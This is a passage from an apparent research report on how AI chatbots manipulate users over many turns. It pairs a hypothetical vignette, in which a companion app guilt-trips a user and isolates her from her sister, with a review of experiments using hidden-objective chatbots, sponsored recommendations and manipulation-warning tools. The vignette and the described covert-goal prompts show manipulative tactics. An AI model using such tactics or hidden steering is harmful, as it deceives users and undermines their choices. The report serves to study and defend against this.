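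In the eighth week, Tess writes a message telling Ruth never to contact her again, and says she may show it to Omar first. "I thought we'd decided this together," the chatbot answers. "It hurts that you'd want to check with him." Tess, who now consults only the chatbot, sends the message without showing it to anyone. Most people would call this manipulation, although someone who thinks manipulation requires intent would blame the company and not the software.

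Each step in this story sets up the next. Because Tess has confided in the app about her childhood, the remark about Omar sounds plausible. Once she discounts Omar, nobody is left to argue for the birthday lunch. Missing the lunch gives Ruth a new grievance, which Tess takes to the app. People who disagree about when the manipulation began could still agree that the influence was growing from the second week on.

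The example also shows how hindsight can mislead. The remark about Ruth's ingratitude looks sinister only because of what came later, and many conversations must include a similar remark and end with the sisters making up. The outcome alone does not prove manipulation either. Tess could have stopped consulting other people even if the chatbot had told her every week to phone Omar. She would then have been dependent on it but not manipulated.

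### The central argument

The three conditions introduced at the start of the report fit together into an argument about how this could happen:

1. A user who cannot see the objective, instructions or tactics behind a chatbot's replies loses the chance to correct for them.
2. A system that adapts to a user tends to find what works on that user, and what works need not be a good reason.
3. The more a user has invested in the exchange, the more it costs to doubt it or leave.
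4. Therefore, a chatbot's influence can grow over many turns without the user noticing or stopping it.

Premise 1 would be false if people who learned the chatbot's hidden objective resisted it no better than people who did not. The premise would matter much less if ordinary users could reliably tell from the text alone that they were being steered.

Researchers could refute premise 2 by showing that a chatbot with access to someone's history and reactions influences that person no more than the same chatbot without that access. Evidence that adaptation mainly helps the chatbot find the reasons that matter to a particular person would also count against the premise, because adaptation would then make the chatbot better at persuasion but not at manipulation.

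Premise 3 would be weakened if long-standing users dropped a chatbot as readily as newcomers after discovering that it had misled them. The comparison is hard to make fairly, because people who like a chatbot are the ones who stay, and they may forgive more for that reason alone.

Even if all three premises are true, the argument needs a fourth: that what the system is optimized for differs from the user's interests at least some of the time. Hidden mechanics and investment only remove obstacles to influence. Only adaptation changes the influence itself, and it does so in whatever direction the training or the company rewards. If Tess's app were rewarded when users reconciled with their families, the same three conditions would make it better at bringing her and Ruth together. The fourth premise seems likely, given what raters and businesses reward, but it is a claim about particular products,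 not about chatbots in general.

The conclusion is also modest, since it concerns what can happen, not how often. It could be true even if one of the premises were false. For example, the guilt trip in the eighth week worked on Tess even though she could see it clearly.

### Two other accounts

Psychiatrists and AI researchers have proposed an explanation that needs no hidden objective. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe a feedback loop between a chatbot and a user's state of mind. People favor information that fits what they already believe, and chatbots tend to agree and to adjust to the tone of a conversation. A suspicious user therefore gets replies that support the suspicion, becomes more certain, and writes messages that draw still more support. The result is a spiral, in which the user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising because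 each side's messages reinforce the other's. (Kartik Chandra and colleagues have modeled such a spiral mathematically.)

To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One played the user, an employee whose team had gone to lunch without them, and the other played the chatbot. The user's level of paranoia varied between runs, and the chatbot had one of six personalities, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, the paranoia in the chatbot's messages predicted the paranoia in the user's next message, with a coefficient of 0.374. The user's paranoia also predicted the chatbot's in the next message, with a coefficient of 0.450. Both effects remained after the researchers controlled for how paranoid each speaker had already been.

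These results show that the two sides' messages can reinforce each other, at least when GPT-4o-mini plays both sides. The results are weaker evidence that an ordinary chatbot drifts into paranoia, because the researchers gave some of the chatbots a paranoid personality from the start to imitate what might emerge in much longer conversations. The researchers call many parts of their proposal speculative and do not know how common such feedback loops are.

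Dohnány and colleagues expect the danger to be greatest for people with mental illness. People with psychosis often reach firm conclusions from little evidence, and socially anxious people may prefer a companion that cannot reject them, which gives them fewer chances to test their beliefs with anyone else. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with folie à deux, a diagnosis in which a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone close. It argues that the comparison is "more figurative than accurate" because the chatbot isn't insane, and that in most reported cases nobody knows what illness the user had. This is a fair criticism of the name, but it doesn't undermine the account of a feedback loop between user and chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues themselves say that a chatbot's "belief" is shorthand for the role it plays.

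*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) attributes the problem to misplaced trust. Users rely on a chatbot that seems supportive while it pursues goals that differ from theirs, which exposes them to covert advertising, political propaganda, nudging and surveillance. Such a chatbot could harm a user with one recommendation, so the paper describes a constant risk more than one that escalates. By this account, Tess's app would be at fault on the first evening if the company wanted above all to keep her chatting, even though the advice that evening was good.

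The two accounts differ on how safe a chatbot would be if a charity ran it with published instructions and no advertising. It should be fairly safe if the danger lies in trusting a system with the wrong goals, but it could do as much harm as a commercial chatbot if the danger lies in a loop between agreeable replies and a troubled mind. Under the three-condition argument, the risk would fall between these two, because publishing the instructions would help, but the chatbot would still adapt to its users and they would still become invested.

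High trust can cause trouble even when the assistant's goals match the user's. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap" in which an assistant that fits its user closely earns trust, gets used more, and so holds the user to past preferences. An app that learned in the second week how angry Tess was might keep catering to that anger after she would otherwise have calmed down. Sycophancy makes the problem worse by hiding the signs that something needs correcting. This supports premise 1, since people can lose the chance to correct an influence even when no one has concealed a bad motive.

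### What a single reply cannot show

Most tests of chatbots give the model one message and grade one reply. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for dark patterns this way. Its 660 prompts are designed to draw out six kinds of behavior, including favoring the developer's own products, posing as a friend, and "sneaking," which means changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it. Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three language models graded the replies.

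Kran and colleagues found that, on average, 48% of replies contained the dark pattern that the prompt was meant to elicit. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%. These models are now old, and because the prompts were adversarial, the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. One of the six categories, willingness to produce harmful content, isn't manipulation of the user. The researchers also could not test companies' private system prompts.

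A test like this can detect a manipulative tactic but not escalation. Almost any grader would pass "Omar hasn't heard everything you've told me" if shown only that sentence. The order of events also matters. In AnthroBench, a test by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues using five-turn conversations, for nine of 14 humanlike behaviors, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn. Humanlike behavior in one turn also made further humanlike behavior more likely in the next.

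### Conversations with simulated users

To study longer exchanges without endangering anyone, researchers have a second language model play the user. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the largest clinical test of this kind in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They created 30 user profiles by combining five vulnerabilities, such as depression, psychosis and insecure attachment, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance, agreement or permission to do something risky. They ran each profile three times with each of nine chatbots, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10.

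The scores rose as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. They were lower throughout for simulated users without a mental health condition. A clustering program sorted the conversations into four types of trajectory: low-risk, where the score hardly changed; gradual escalation, where it climbed turn by turn; early escalation, where it jumped after the first turn and stayed high; and recovery, where it rose and then fell.

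The boundaries between these types are blurred, although Weilnhammer and colleagues call the types robust. On a standard measure of how well clusters separate, where 1 is perfect and 0 means they overlap, the four types scored 0.32, and three or five types would have scored nearly as well. It is safer to treat them as regions of a continuous spread. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) proposes that users pass through four phases on the way from harmless use to psychosis, but the conversations that recovered suggest that a bad start does not have to lead there.

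The same study comes closest to testing whether earlier steps help later ones. In about 500 conversations, the researchers replaced the first reply that scored 7 or more with a calmer one and reran the conversation from there. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than in an unaltered rerun, by an average of about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale, and the difference did not clearly fade over five turns. The effect is small, but it shows that one bad reply caused the next ones to be somewhat worse.

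It is less certain how much of the overall rise came from the chatbots, because the researchers had told the simulated user to plan messages that would provoke a failure. The scores also measure risk to mental health, and manipulative language is only part of that risk. The scoring model rated each exchange without the rest of the conversation, so it could have missed a reply that was harmful only because of what came before. Otherwise, its ratings were about as good as a clinician's. They correlated with doctors' ratings at 0.49, while the doctors' ratings correlated with each other's at 0.41.

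*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 manipulation strategies in three groups. One group distorts information, for example by inventing facts or faking authority. Another targets emotions through flattery, false urgency, dependency or emotional blackmail. The third consists of strategic moves such as bluffing or pretending to concede a point. Thirteen models each had 1,000 four-turn conversations about topics such as purchases, careers and emotional troubles, with a hidden instruction stating the assistant's main objective. GPT-4o played the user and scored each strategy from 0 to 10.

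The tactics changed in a regular order. Vague answers, agreement and attempts to reframe the user's problem were most common early on. Invented facts, false authority and bait came mainly in the middle, and dependency and emotional blackmail toward the end. Yue and colleagues read this as a staged campaign that defines the issue, shapes the facts and finally applies emotional pressure. The sequence resembles the way the influence grew stronger in Tess's story. But people discussing any personal problem tend to define it first, then go into details and finish on a personal note, and the study does not compare the sequence with the order in which honest advice unfolds.

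Hidden instructions affected some models. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to steer the user, prolong the conversation or increase dependence, its dependency score rose by 0.70 and its emotional blackmail score by 0.36. When they told it to respect the user's autonomy, its dependency score fell by 1.41 and its emotional blackmail score by 1.03. The simulated user's resistance to GPT-5.4 hardly changed under either instruction.

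Some of the scores are hard to interpret. Across models and scenario types, higher manipulation was associated with much lower resistance in the simulated user (a correlation of −0.89), but the same GPT-4o model played the user and gave both ratings. "Strategic sandbagging," one of the most frequent strategies, was associated with slightly higher resistance, and it became more common when the researchers told DeepSeek to be objective. GPT-4o may have counted some ordinary caution as manipulation.

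In *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), the user escalates. Claude Sonnet 4 played the user as one of four people, among them Ray, a 58-year-old widowed engineer who begins with small talk. The researchers instructed it to treat the chatbot more and more as a person, a loved one or a substitute for other people, and to continue despite any pushback. In a control condition, the simulated user did none of this. Eight models produced 800 conversations of up to 12 turns, and a judge scored each reply from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment.

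When all three kinds of pressure were combined, six of the eight models, all but the two Claude models, encouraged the attachment significantly more than in the control condition. Changes within conversations are more relevant to escalation. Gemini 3 Flash became more willing to accept being treated as a person by about a third of a point per turn. GPT-5 also gave more encouragement than in the control condition, but its scores stayed flat from turn to turn. So pressure from the user does not by itself determine whether a conversation escalates.

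The size of these effects depends on which model judges them. The main judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which also played the user. A second judge, GPT-5.2, found a significant increase under combined pressure in only four models. The judges gave different verdicts on ten of 24 narrower comparisons, and on seven they differed on the direction of the effect. Both ranked the models in almost the same order, so Singh and colleagues rely on the ranking. Their test also leaves out manipulation that the chatbot initiates, such as becoming possessive or pleading with a user who wants to leave.

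### Why simulated users are weak evidence about people

These tests measure a chatbot's propensity to manipulate. They provide much weaker evidence of efficacy, meaning whether the manipulation works, because the user is a program. A simulated Tess has no sister to lose, has spent no evenings confiding in the app, and cannot be lonely. She stops talking only when her instructions call for it or she reaches the turn limit. In the attachment test, the simulated user could not change her mind because the researchers had forbidden it.

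Language models that simulate users also behave differently from real people. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), several studies have found them predictable, cooperative and tidy in what they write. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback, and more capable models were not reliably more lifelike. The tasks were practical, unlike a personal conversation about a family quarrel, but a simulated user who is too easily pleased would be a poor guide to when a real person becomes suspicious. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons found simulated users poor at predicting how well a system performs with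 real ones, and that simulated users can hide differences between demographic groups.

In the clinical audit, doctors rated 80% of the simulated exchanges as broadly plausible or genuine, but they judged one message at a time. A simulated person's messages can each be plausible even when the way that person changes their mind over ten turns is not.

Researchers still use simulated users because the alternative is to deliberately expose vulnerable people to manipulation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a newer test, uses Claude Sonnet 5 to simulate the user for at most six turns. Logs from people who came to harm are more direct evidence, but those people are not a random sample.

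An agreeable simulated user may make a chatbot look more influential than it is, while a limit of six or 12 turns may make it look safer than it is. When Singh and colleagues let one conversation run to 36 turns, an older Grok model eventually called the user "my beloved" and supported a decision to live entirely for the chatbot. This was a single run with a user programmed to push the chatbot, but a 12-turn test would have stopped long before that point.

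## First condition: the user cannot see what drives the replies

Only experiments on people can show whether concealment makes a chatbot's influence harder to resist, because a simulated user has no judgment of its own to protect. Researchers have run several such experiments since 2025. These experiments can test whether people who learn what drives a chatbot's replies resist its influence better than people who don't, without settling whether influence must be hidden to count as manipulation.

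### What can be hidden

A user may be unable to see a chatbot's objective, its sponsor, its instructions, its profile of the user, or the tactic used in a particular message. Seeing each of these would help the user in a different way.

If the nurse knew that the hospital's chatbot was meant to fill open shifts, they could discount its encouragement to work and give more weight to any advice to rest, because that advice would go against its purpose. Without knowing the objective, the nurse cannot tell which replies to discount, and can only trust all of them or reject good advice along with bad.

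Knowing the sponsor's name helps users even if nobody reveals the objective. Someone who learns that a hotel chain paid for a recommendation can guess how it is biased and look for an opinion the chain didn't pay for. They also know whom to complain to.

Reading a chatbot's instructions can show a user what its replies leave out. The hospital's system prompt might forbid any mention of a staffing agency that pays better for the same work. A careful reader could then check every sentence of the chatbot's answer and find nothing false. Only someone who had read the prompt would know to look elsewhere for information about agencies.

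The system's information about the user matters because a remark tailored to it can be mistaken for insight. Suppose the platform's memory contains a line describing the nurse as anxious about money. If the nurse could read that line, they would recognize that the next remark about bills was based on it, and could correct the line if it was wrong.

A nurse who knows all of this may still hurry to accept a shift after reading that only two places are left. But a nurse who recognizes the tactic can ask how many places there really are, or wait a day.

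These things can be hidden from users unintentionally. A developer may not know that training has made a model flattering, and so can't disclose it on a label. Most experiments so far have studied a simpler case, in which the researchers deliberately concealed an objective they had written.

### Chatbots with a covert goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three chatbots. Each person considered three imaginary problems, either about spending money or about emotional difficulties, and rated four possible solutions, one good and three harmful, before and after the conversation. The harmful solutions included buying products that were excessive or encouraged dependence, and coping through withdrawal or self-blame.

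The neutral chatbot aimed to benefit the user. The second had a hidden objective of steering the user toward a harmful solution. The third had a hidden objective and a set of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature, such as charm, guilt trips and urgency.

In the money problems, people switched to a harmful solution in 61.4% of cases with the second chatbot and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%.) In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. People also switched to the good solution much more often with the neutral chatbot, in 31.7% of the money cases compared with 5.3% with the second chatbot. These are large differences for a single conversation, although the participants had no money of their own at stake.

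The extra tactics hardly changed what people chose. The third chatbot led them to a harmful solution in 59.6% of the money cases and 41.5% of the emotional ones. But the tactics made its motives easier to detect. Participants were asked for feedback without any mention of ulterior motives, yet 28.9% of those who had discussed money with the third chatbot brought them up, compared with 13.2% for the second. In the emotional cases, fewer than one in ten mentioned them for either chatbot. At least three quarters of every group found their chatbot helpful. Some people may have suspected more than they wrote, since nobody asked them directly. Still, a company that wanted to steer people without their noticing might do better to give the chatbot an objective but no tactics.

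A much larger project at Google DeepMind also found that adding tactics often made little difference. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The conversations were about public policy, investments or health supplements. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, talked to the chatbot for at least five turns and rated their opinion again. They could then act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus to donate, invest or try a supplement.

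One version of the chatbot had a covert goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative cues. The other had the same covert goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The control group turned over information cards instead of using a chatbot, and these cards also favored one side.

A language model then checked the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to guilt or fear and false urgency. It detected at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version with explicit instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the version with only a goal. A goal alone was enough to produce some manipulative language, even when the chatbot was told not to deceive people.

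The explicit instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, but the two versions often had similar effects. On policy, both generally influenced people more than the cards did, and did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, both also influenced people more than the cards did. The version with explicit instructions was better at strengthening views people already leaned toward, but no better at reversing their views or getting them to stake their bonus.

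On health, by contrast, people who already leaned toward a supplement were less likely to become surer of it after talking to the chatbot with only a covert goal than after reading the cards. But the chatbot with explicit instructions reversed more preferences than either the cards or the other chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the health cards were unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from a focus group, and that the model's safety training on health made it dull. Participants rated it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

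Some tactics may backfire. In the policy conversations, people moved less toward the chatbot's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned other groups. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests they ran. The chatbot may also have used guilt mainly when someone was already resisting.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* tests the covert goal in everyday advice. In this experiment, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o a question such as "Should I start investing?" and continued for five to ten turns. The model had a harmful hidden incentive, such as pushing risky investments, a hidden incentive meant to benefit the user, or no hidden incentive. With either hidden incentive, it also had manipulative tactics to draw on. The researchers ran each of these three versions with and without a profile of the user,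 for six conditions in total.

Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even at high risk. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that they would move toward the harmful belief. Beliefs moved by an average of almost 16 points out of 100, but this average includes movement in either direction and people whose chatbot had no hidden incentive, so it does not measure the effect of manipulation.

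The researchers also ran existing methods for detecting manipulative or deceptive language on the conversations. The scores hardly predicted how far anyone's belief moved. The one exception, a rating of the conversation's overall persuasiveness, correlated only weakly with belief change (0.137). This fits the Google DeepMind result. If the tactics visible in a text are such a poor guide to its effect, users who watch for suspicious phrases will probably miss much of the influence.

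None of these experiments isolates the effect of concealment. Sabour and colleagues compared a harmful goal with a helpful one, so both the goal and the secrecy changed. Google DeepMind's control group had no chatbot. *The Hidden Puppet Master* varied whether there was an incentive and whom it served, but participants learned of the incentive only afterward. All three show that a chatbot with a covert goal can move people toward that goal, though people might have moved just as far if they had known about it. To measure the effect of secrecy, researchers have to keep the chatbot and its goal the same and tell only some users about the goal.

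### The same goal, hidden and disclosed

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults. Each person discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model. The chatbot was instructed to win support for a particular position with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. All participants were told that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The control group was told nothing more, while a second group also saw a prominent label stating that the messages were AI-generated.

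The third group saw the same label, along with a card that told them the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, what position it would argue for and how. The card also quoted the instructions, including the one to conceal the goal, and a banner repeated the warning throughout the conversation. The researchers kept the group assignments off the chatbot's server, so the chatbot could not adjust to what a person had read.

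In the control group, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. It rose by 13.1 points with the AI label and by 6.3 with the full disclosure. The label probably failed because people already knew they had been talking to an AI, including at least 98% of the control group. The full disclosure made people argue back more in their heads and rate the conversation as more manipulative, but it did not make them significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so they did not cut the conversation short.

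This is the clearest evidence that concealment matters. The experiment probably understates the effect of disclosure in one respect, because even the control group knew that a campaign was behind the conversation. It could overstate the effect in other respects. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which earlier research had found people easy to persuade, and ten seconds with a mandatory card is more attention than most people give to a notice on a website. They also disclosed three things at once (the goal, the method and the order to conceal them), so the effect cannot be attributed to any one of them.

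Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that this requirement does little for chatbots, and point instead to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsor. Because a company could misstate its chatbot's purpose, they argue that a disclosure of purpose should be binding and open to audit.

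Less detailed warnings can also help. In the first experiment of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), which had 1,992 participants, a general warning before the conversation reduced persuasion by 1.81 points on a scale that combined attitudes with a donation decision. The effect of warnings did not vary significantly across the topics in this experiment and a second one.

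Users can resist a chatbot without judging it well, though. The campaign chatbot had instructions to build a logical case and avoid emotional appeals. Where its facts were accurate and fairly chosen, someone who ignored its arguments after reading the card may have ended up with a less well-founded opinion. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a policy question. ChatGPT tried to change their minds while remaining truthful. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that its training data favored sources from the opposing party. The warning made ChatGPT less persuasive, which in this case kept people further from the expert consensus.

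A good disclosure would make people reject bad reasons and keep good ones. None of these experiments shows whether that happened, because they measure how far opinions moved, not whether the opinions improved.

### Paid recommendations

Advertising is the most familiar reason to slant an answer. In a survey of 48 people in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), only 4.2% found ads in chatbot replies acceptable, and one participant worried that people would miss hidden ads because they trust AI. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) gives a reason for this worry. A shopping assistant can emphasize one of a customer's needs and then suggest a more expensive product that meets it, and the customer may not be able to tell this from help.

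Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how often people notice. They recruited 2,012 regular readers of e-books and asked each to choose one book from a catalog of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Of the books that came up, a program randomly marked one in five as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. The rest each talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

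On the search page, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. The figure was 26.8% with a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, so conversation alone made little difference. It rose to 61.2% when the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

Only 22.3% of the people who talked to this persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. Those who did were usually right about which books it favored. The chatbot seldom lied. Instead, it wrote roughly 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one, and added warnings and reservations to its descriptions of the unsponsored books. These reservations predicted whether someone chose a sponsored book more strongly than any form of praise did. A customer who checked each sentence about the sponsored book would have missed this slant,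 because it was in what the chatbot wrote about the other books.

In another version, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some products and put a "Sponsored" label beside each one. In this version, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, which was 5.7 points lower than in the unlabeled version but not a statistically significant difference. With about 400 people in each group, the researchers had planned to detect differences of about ten points, so they may have missed a modest effect of the label. They also ran this version about two weeks after the unlabeled one, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment. In some conversations, the chatbot presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

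Salvi and colleagues scored how accurately people could identify the promoted books, giving zero to anyone who reported no bias. The score was 17.9% without labels and only 35.1% with them. It seems odd that people missed a bias that was labelled, but some may have thought the question was about something beyond the labels, such as whether the chatbot had been unfair.

In the last version, the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent. It promoted the sponsored books more gently, and 40.7% of people chose one. The detection score fell to 9.5%. Secrecy made the influence weaker but much harder to notice, and a seller who wants repeat customers may prefer this.

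The harm in this experiment is hard to see in the outcomes. Because the program picked sponsored books at random from the relevant results, they should have suited people about as well as the others. After the experiment, participants could swap their book for a dollar, and the persuasive chatbot did not make them significantly more likely to do so. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasive versions. Most people who had first kept their book kept it again. The chatbot damaged people's comparison of the books, which harms the process of choosing even when the chosen book is good. A real advertiser would have no reason to promote books at random, and could use the same method to sell a bad one.

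OpenAI promises to keep ads separate from ChatGPT's answers. The experiment tests a different arrangement, in which the chatbot's product recommendation is itself the ad. A label may be more effective on an ad in a separate box than on one inside a reply. If a chatbot favored a brand without being paid to, its recommendations would carry no label.

### Warnings during the conversation

A disclosure at the start of a conversation cannot identify a tactic the chatbot uses ten messages later. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 2026) therefore built DISARM, an interface that exposes manipulation as it happens. They tested it on 488 Americans who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money toward high-risk decisions. All participants talked to the same kind of chatbot for seven to ten messages,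 and about half had DISARM.

After the third reply, these users saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could click on a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, how it might work on them and the hidden incentive behind it. A running summary, modeled on a nutrition label, showed the share of replies that used a tactic.

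People's beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's objective on a 100-point scale without DISARM, and 3.3 points with it. Smith and colleagues therefore reduced the influence even after it had begun, at least within a single conversation. DISARM users also rated the chatbot as less ethical and its advice as more biased. Their confidence in their own opinions still rose by about 11 points, the same as for people who had seen no warnings.

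The result probably overstates what such a tool could do in practice. Before each reply, the chatbot had to choose its tactic and incentive, and DISARM displayed that choice. No company that wanted to manipulate people would supply this information. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them. The chatbot also had instructions to back off when a user resisted, so people who pushed back because of a warning may have faced milder manipulation afterward.

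Recognizing the manipulation did not reliably lead users to resist it during the conversation. The researchers found no pushback in 40.5% of the 1,927 messages that DISARM users wrote. Users argued with what the chatbot said in 28.4% of messages but challenged its motives in only 4.6%. Users who went along with the chatbot more often tended to move further toward its objective. Those who more often confronted it about its motives did not move significantly less toward that objective, although their beliefs changed less overall. Challenging the chatbot's motives may be less useful than answering its arguments, but users chose their own responses, so the data cannot settle that.

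*AI Watchdog* tests warnings that don't depend on the manipulative chatbot's cooperation. A separate language model checked each exchange for five dark patterns, including flattery, brand bias and claims to human experience. When it found one, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and a message invited the user to think again. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot used a dark pattern at ten set points, each followed by a decision.

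Participants in all conditions could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted dark patterns. Without any intervention, participants followed the chatbot's slanted suggestions 71.7% of the time. Live warnings that they could dismiss reduced this to 53.7%. In one decision, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its neighbor. Half of the control group chose it, compared with 13% of those who received these warnings.

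People who saw the warnings made better choices, but they were not significantly more likely to flag a message or to report afterward that dark patterns had been present. Participants flagged the chatbot's claims to human experience more often than any other pattern, 14% of the time, but still followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them. *AI Watchdog* also cites an earlier experiment in which people recognized that an assistant was steering their purchases but often chose the promoted product anyway.

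Other forms of the intervention had smaller effects. Compliance was 63% when people had to write a response before continuing and about 60% when they were taught about dark patterns beforehand. Neither rate was significantly below the control group's. With only 30 people in each condition, the experiment was too small to show that dismissable warnings work better than these alternatives.

The barking may also have made people cautious about everything. The classifier disagreed with the script on about a fifth of the chatbot's messages, and most of these disagreements were alarms where the researchers had planned no dark pattern. A tool that makes people reject slanted and sound suggestions equally would look successful in this experiment, because the reported measure covers only the slanted ones. The DISARM study offers some reason for concern, since general trust in AI fell after people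 learned the truth about the manipulative chatbot, including among those who had never seen a warning.

### Can open influence work as well?

Hiding a tactic may not matter much if people can recognize it and still go along with it. The father's guilt trip in the earlier example worked even though it was obvious. In the bookshop experiment, the labeled chatbot outsold the covert one. On this view, exposing a chatbot's purpose would satisfy a regulator but wouldn't protect users.

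| Experiment | What people learned | Influence without it | Influence with it | What they still could not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | That the chatbot was an AI | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | Its instructions and order to conceal its goal |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Also its goal, method and instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points | Which facts it left out |
| Salvi and colleagues | Which books were sponsored | 61.2% chose one | 55.5% chose one | How it played down the other books |
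| Smith and colleagues | The tactic and incentive behind each reply | 15.3 points | 3.3 points | Very little |
| *AI Watchdog* | That a reply might contain a dark pattern | 71.7% complied | 53.7% complied | The objective behind it |

The points and percentages measure different things, and the experiments used different models and subjects. But the table suggests why the "Sponsored" label had so little effect. The label disclosed which books someone had paid to promote, but not that the chatbot had attached reservations to the rest. Readers would have needed a fair description of the other books to correct for that. The result for the labeled chatbot is therefore weak evidence that fully open influence works as well as hidden influence.

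The covert chatbot sold less than the labeled one because it was told to be subtle and so pushed less hard. Salvi and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how the chatbots wrote about the books, so the result doesn't show that openness helps either.

The objection is right that some influence remained after disclosure. People who had read the campaign chatbot's instructions still moved 6.3 points toward its position. Some of this shift may be reasonable, since they were hearing new evidence, but they may also have corrected too little, because people who know that a source is partial still have to guess by how much. Kartik Chandra and colleagues' mathematical model of spirals bears on whether such knowledge is enough, because it includes a user who knows that the chatbot flatters. Exposure may weaken an appeal to guilt or loneliness less than it weakens an argument about policy.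 DISARM exposed emotional tactics along with other kinds, but Smith and colleagues did not separately measure how much exposure weakened the emotional ones.

A company may also have reason to hide its chatbot's purpose even when open influence would work, because hiding it could prevent complaints. People who read the campaign chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

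These tests support Premise 1 of the central argument, that users lose the chance to correct for what they cannot see, but only in a narrower form. Learning that a chatbot is an AI does not help people who already know, and a sponsor's label may not help much. Learning the chatbot's goal and tactics does help, and ordinary users seldom work these out for themselves. However, all of this evidence comes from single sessions with a written objective, and a model that has become sycophantic through training has no such instruction to disclose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect that a warning may lose its effect as people get used to it, and someone who talks to a companion app every evening for two months would see the same warning in about 60 conversations.

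## Second condition: the system adapts to the person

Unlike a fixed warning, a chatbot adapts its replies to the person reading them, and much of its usefulness comes from this. Premise 2 of the central argument is that such a system tends to find what influences a particular user, which may not be a good reason.

Users make some of the adjustments themselves, for example by choosing a blunter tone in the settings. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on social robots, calls this customisation and distinguishes it from changes that the machine makes by itself, either in response to the situation or from a stored model of one individual. People usually know about the settings they have chosen, but they are less likely to notice the changes the machine makes, which happen on four timescales.

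| Timescale | What the system learns from | How long the change lasts | Does anyone have to intend manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next reply | The latest message and, in some experiments, signals such as heart rate | One reply | No, because models match the text they are given |
| The whole conversation | Everything the user and the chatbot have written so far | Until the conversation ends | No, for the same reason |
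| Memory across sessions | Facts and summaries saved from earlier conversations | Until someone deletes or rewrites them | No, it is enough that the software saves a one-sided record |
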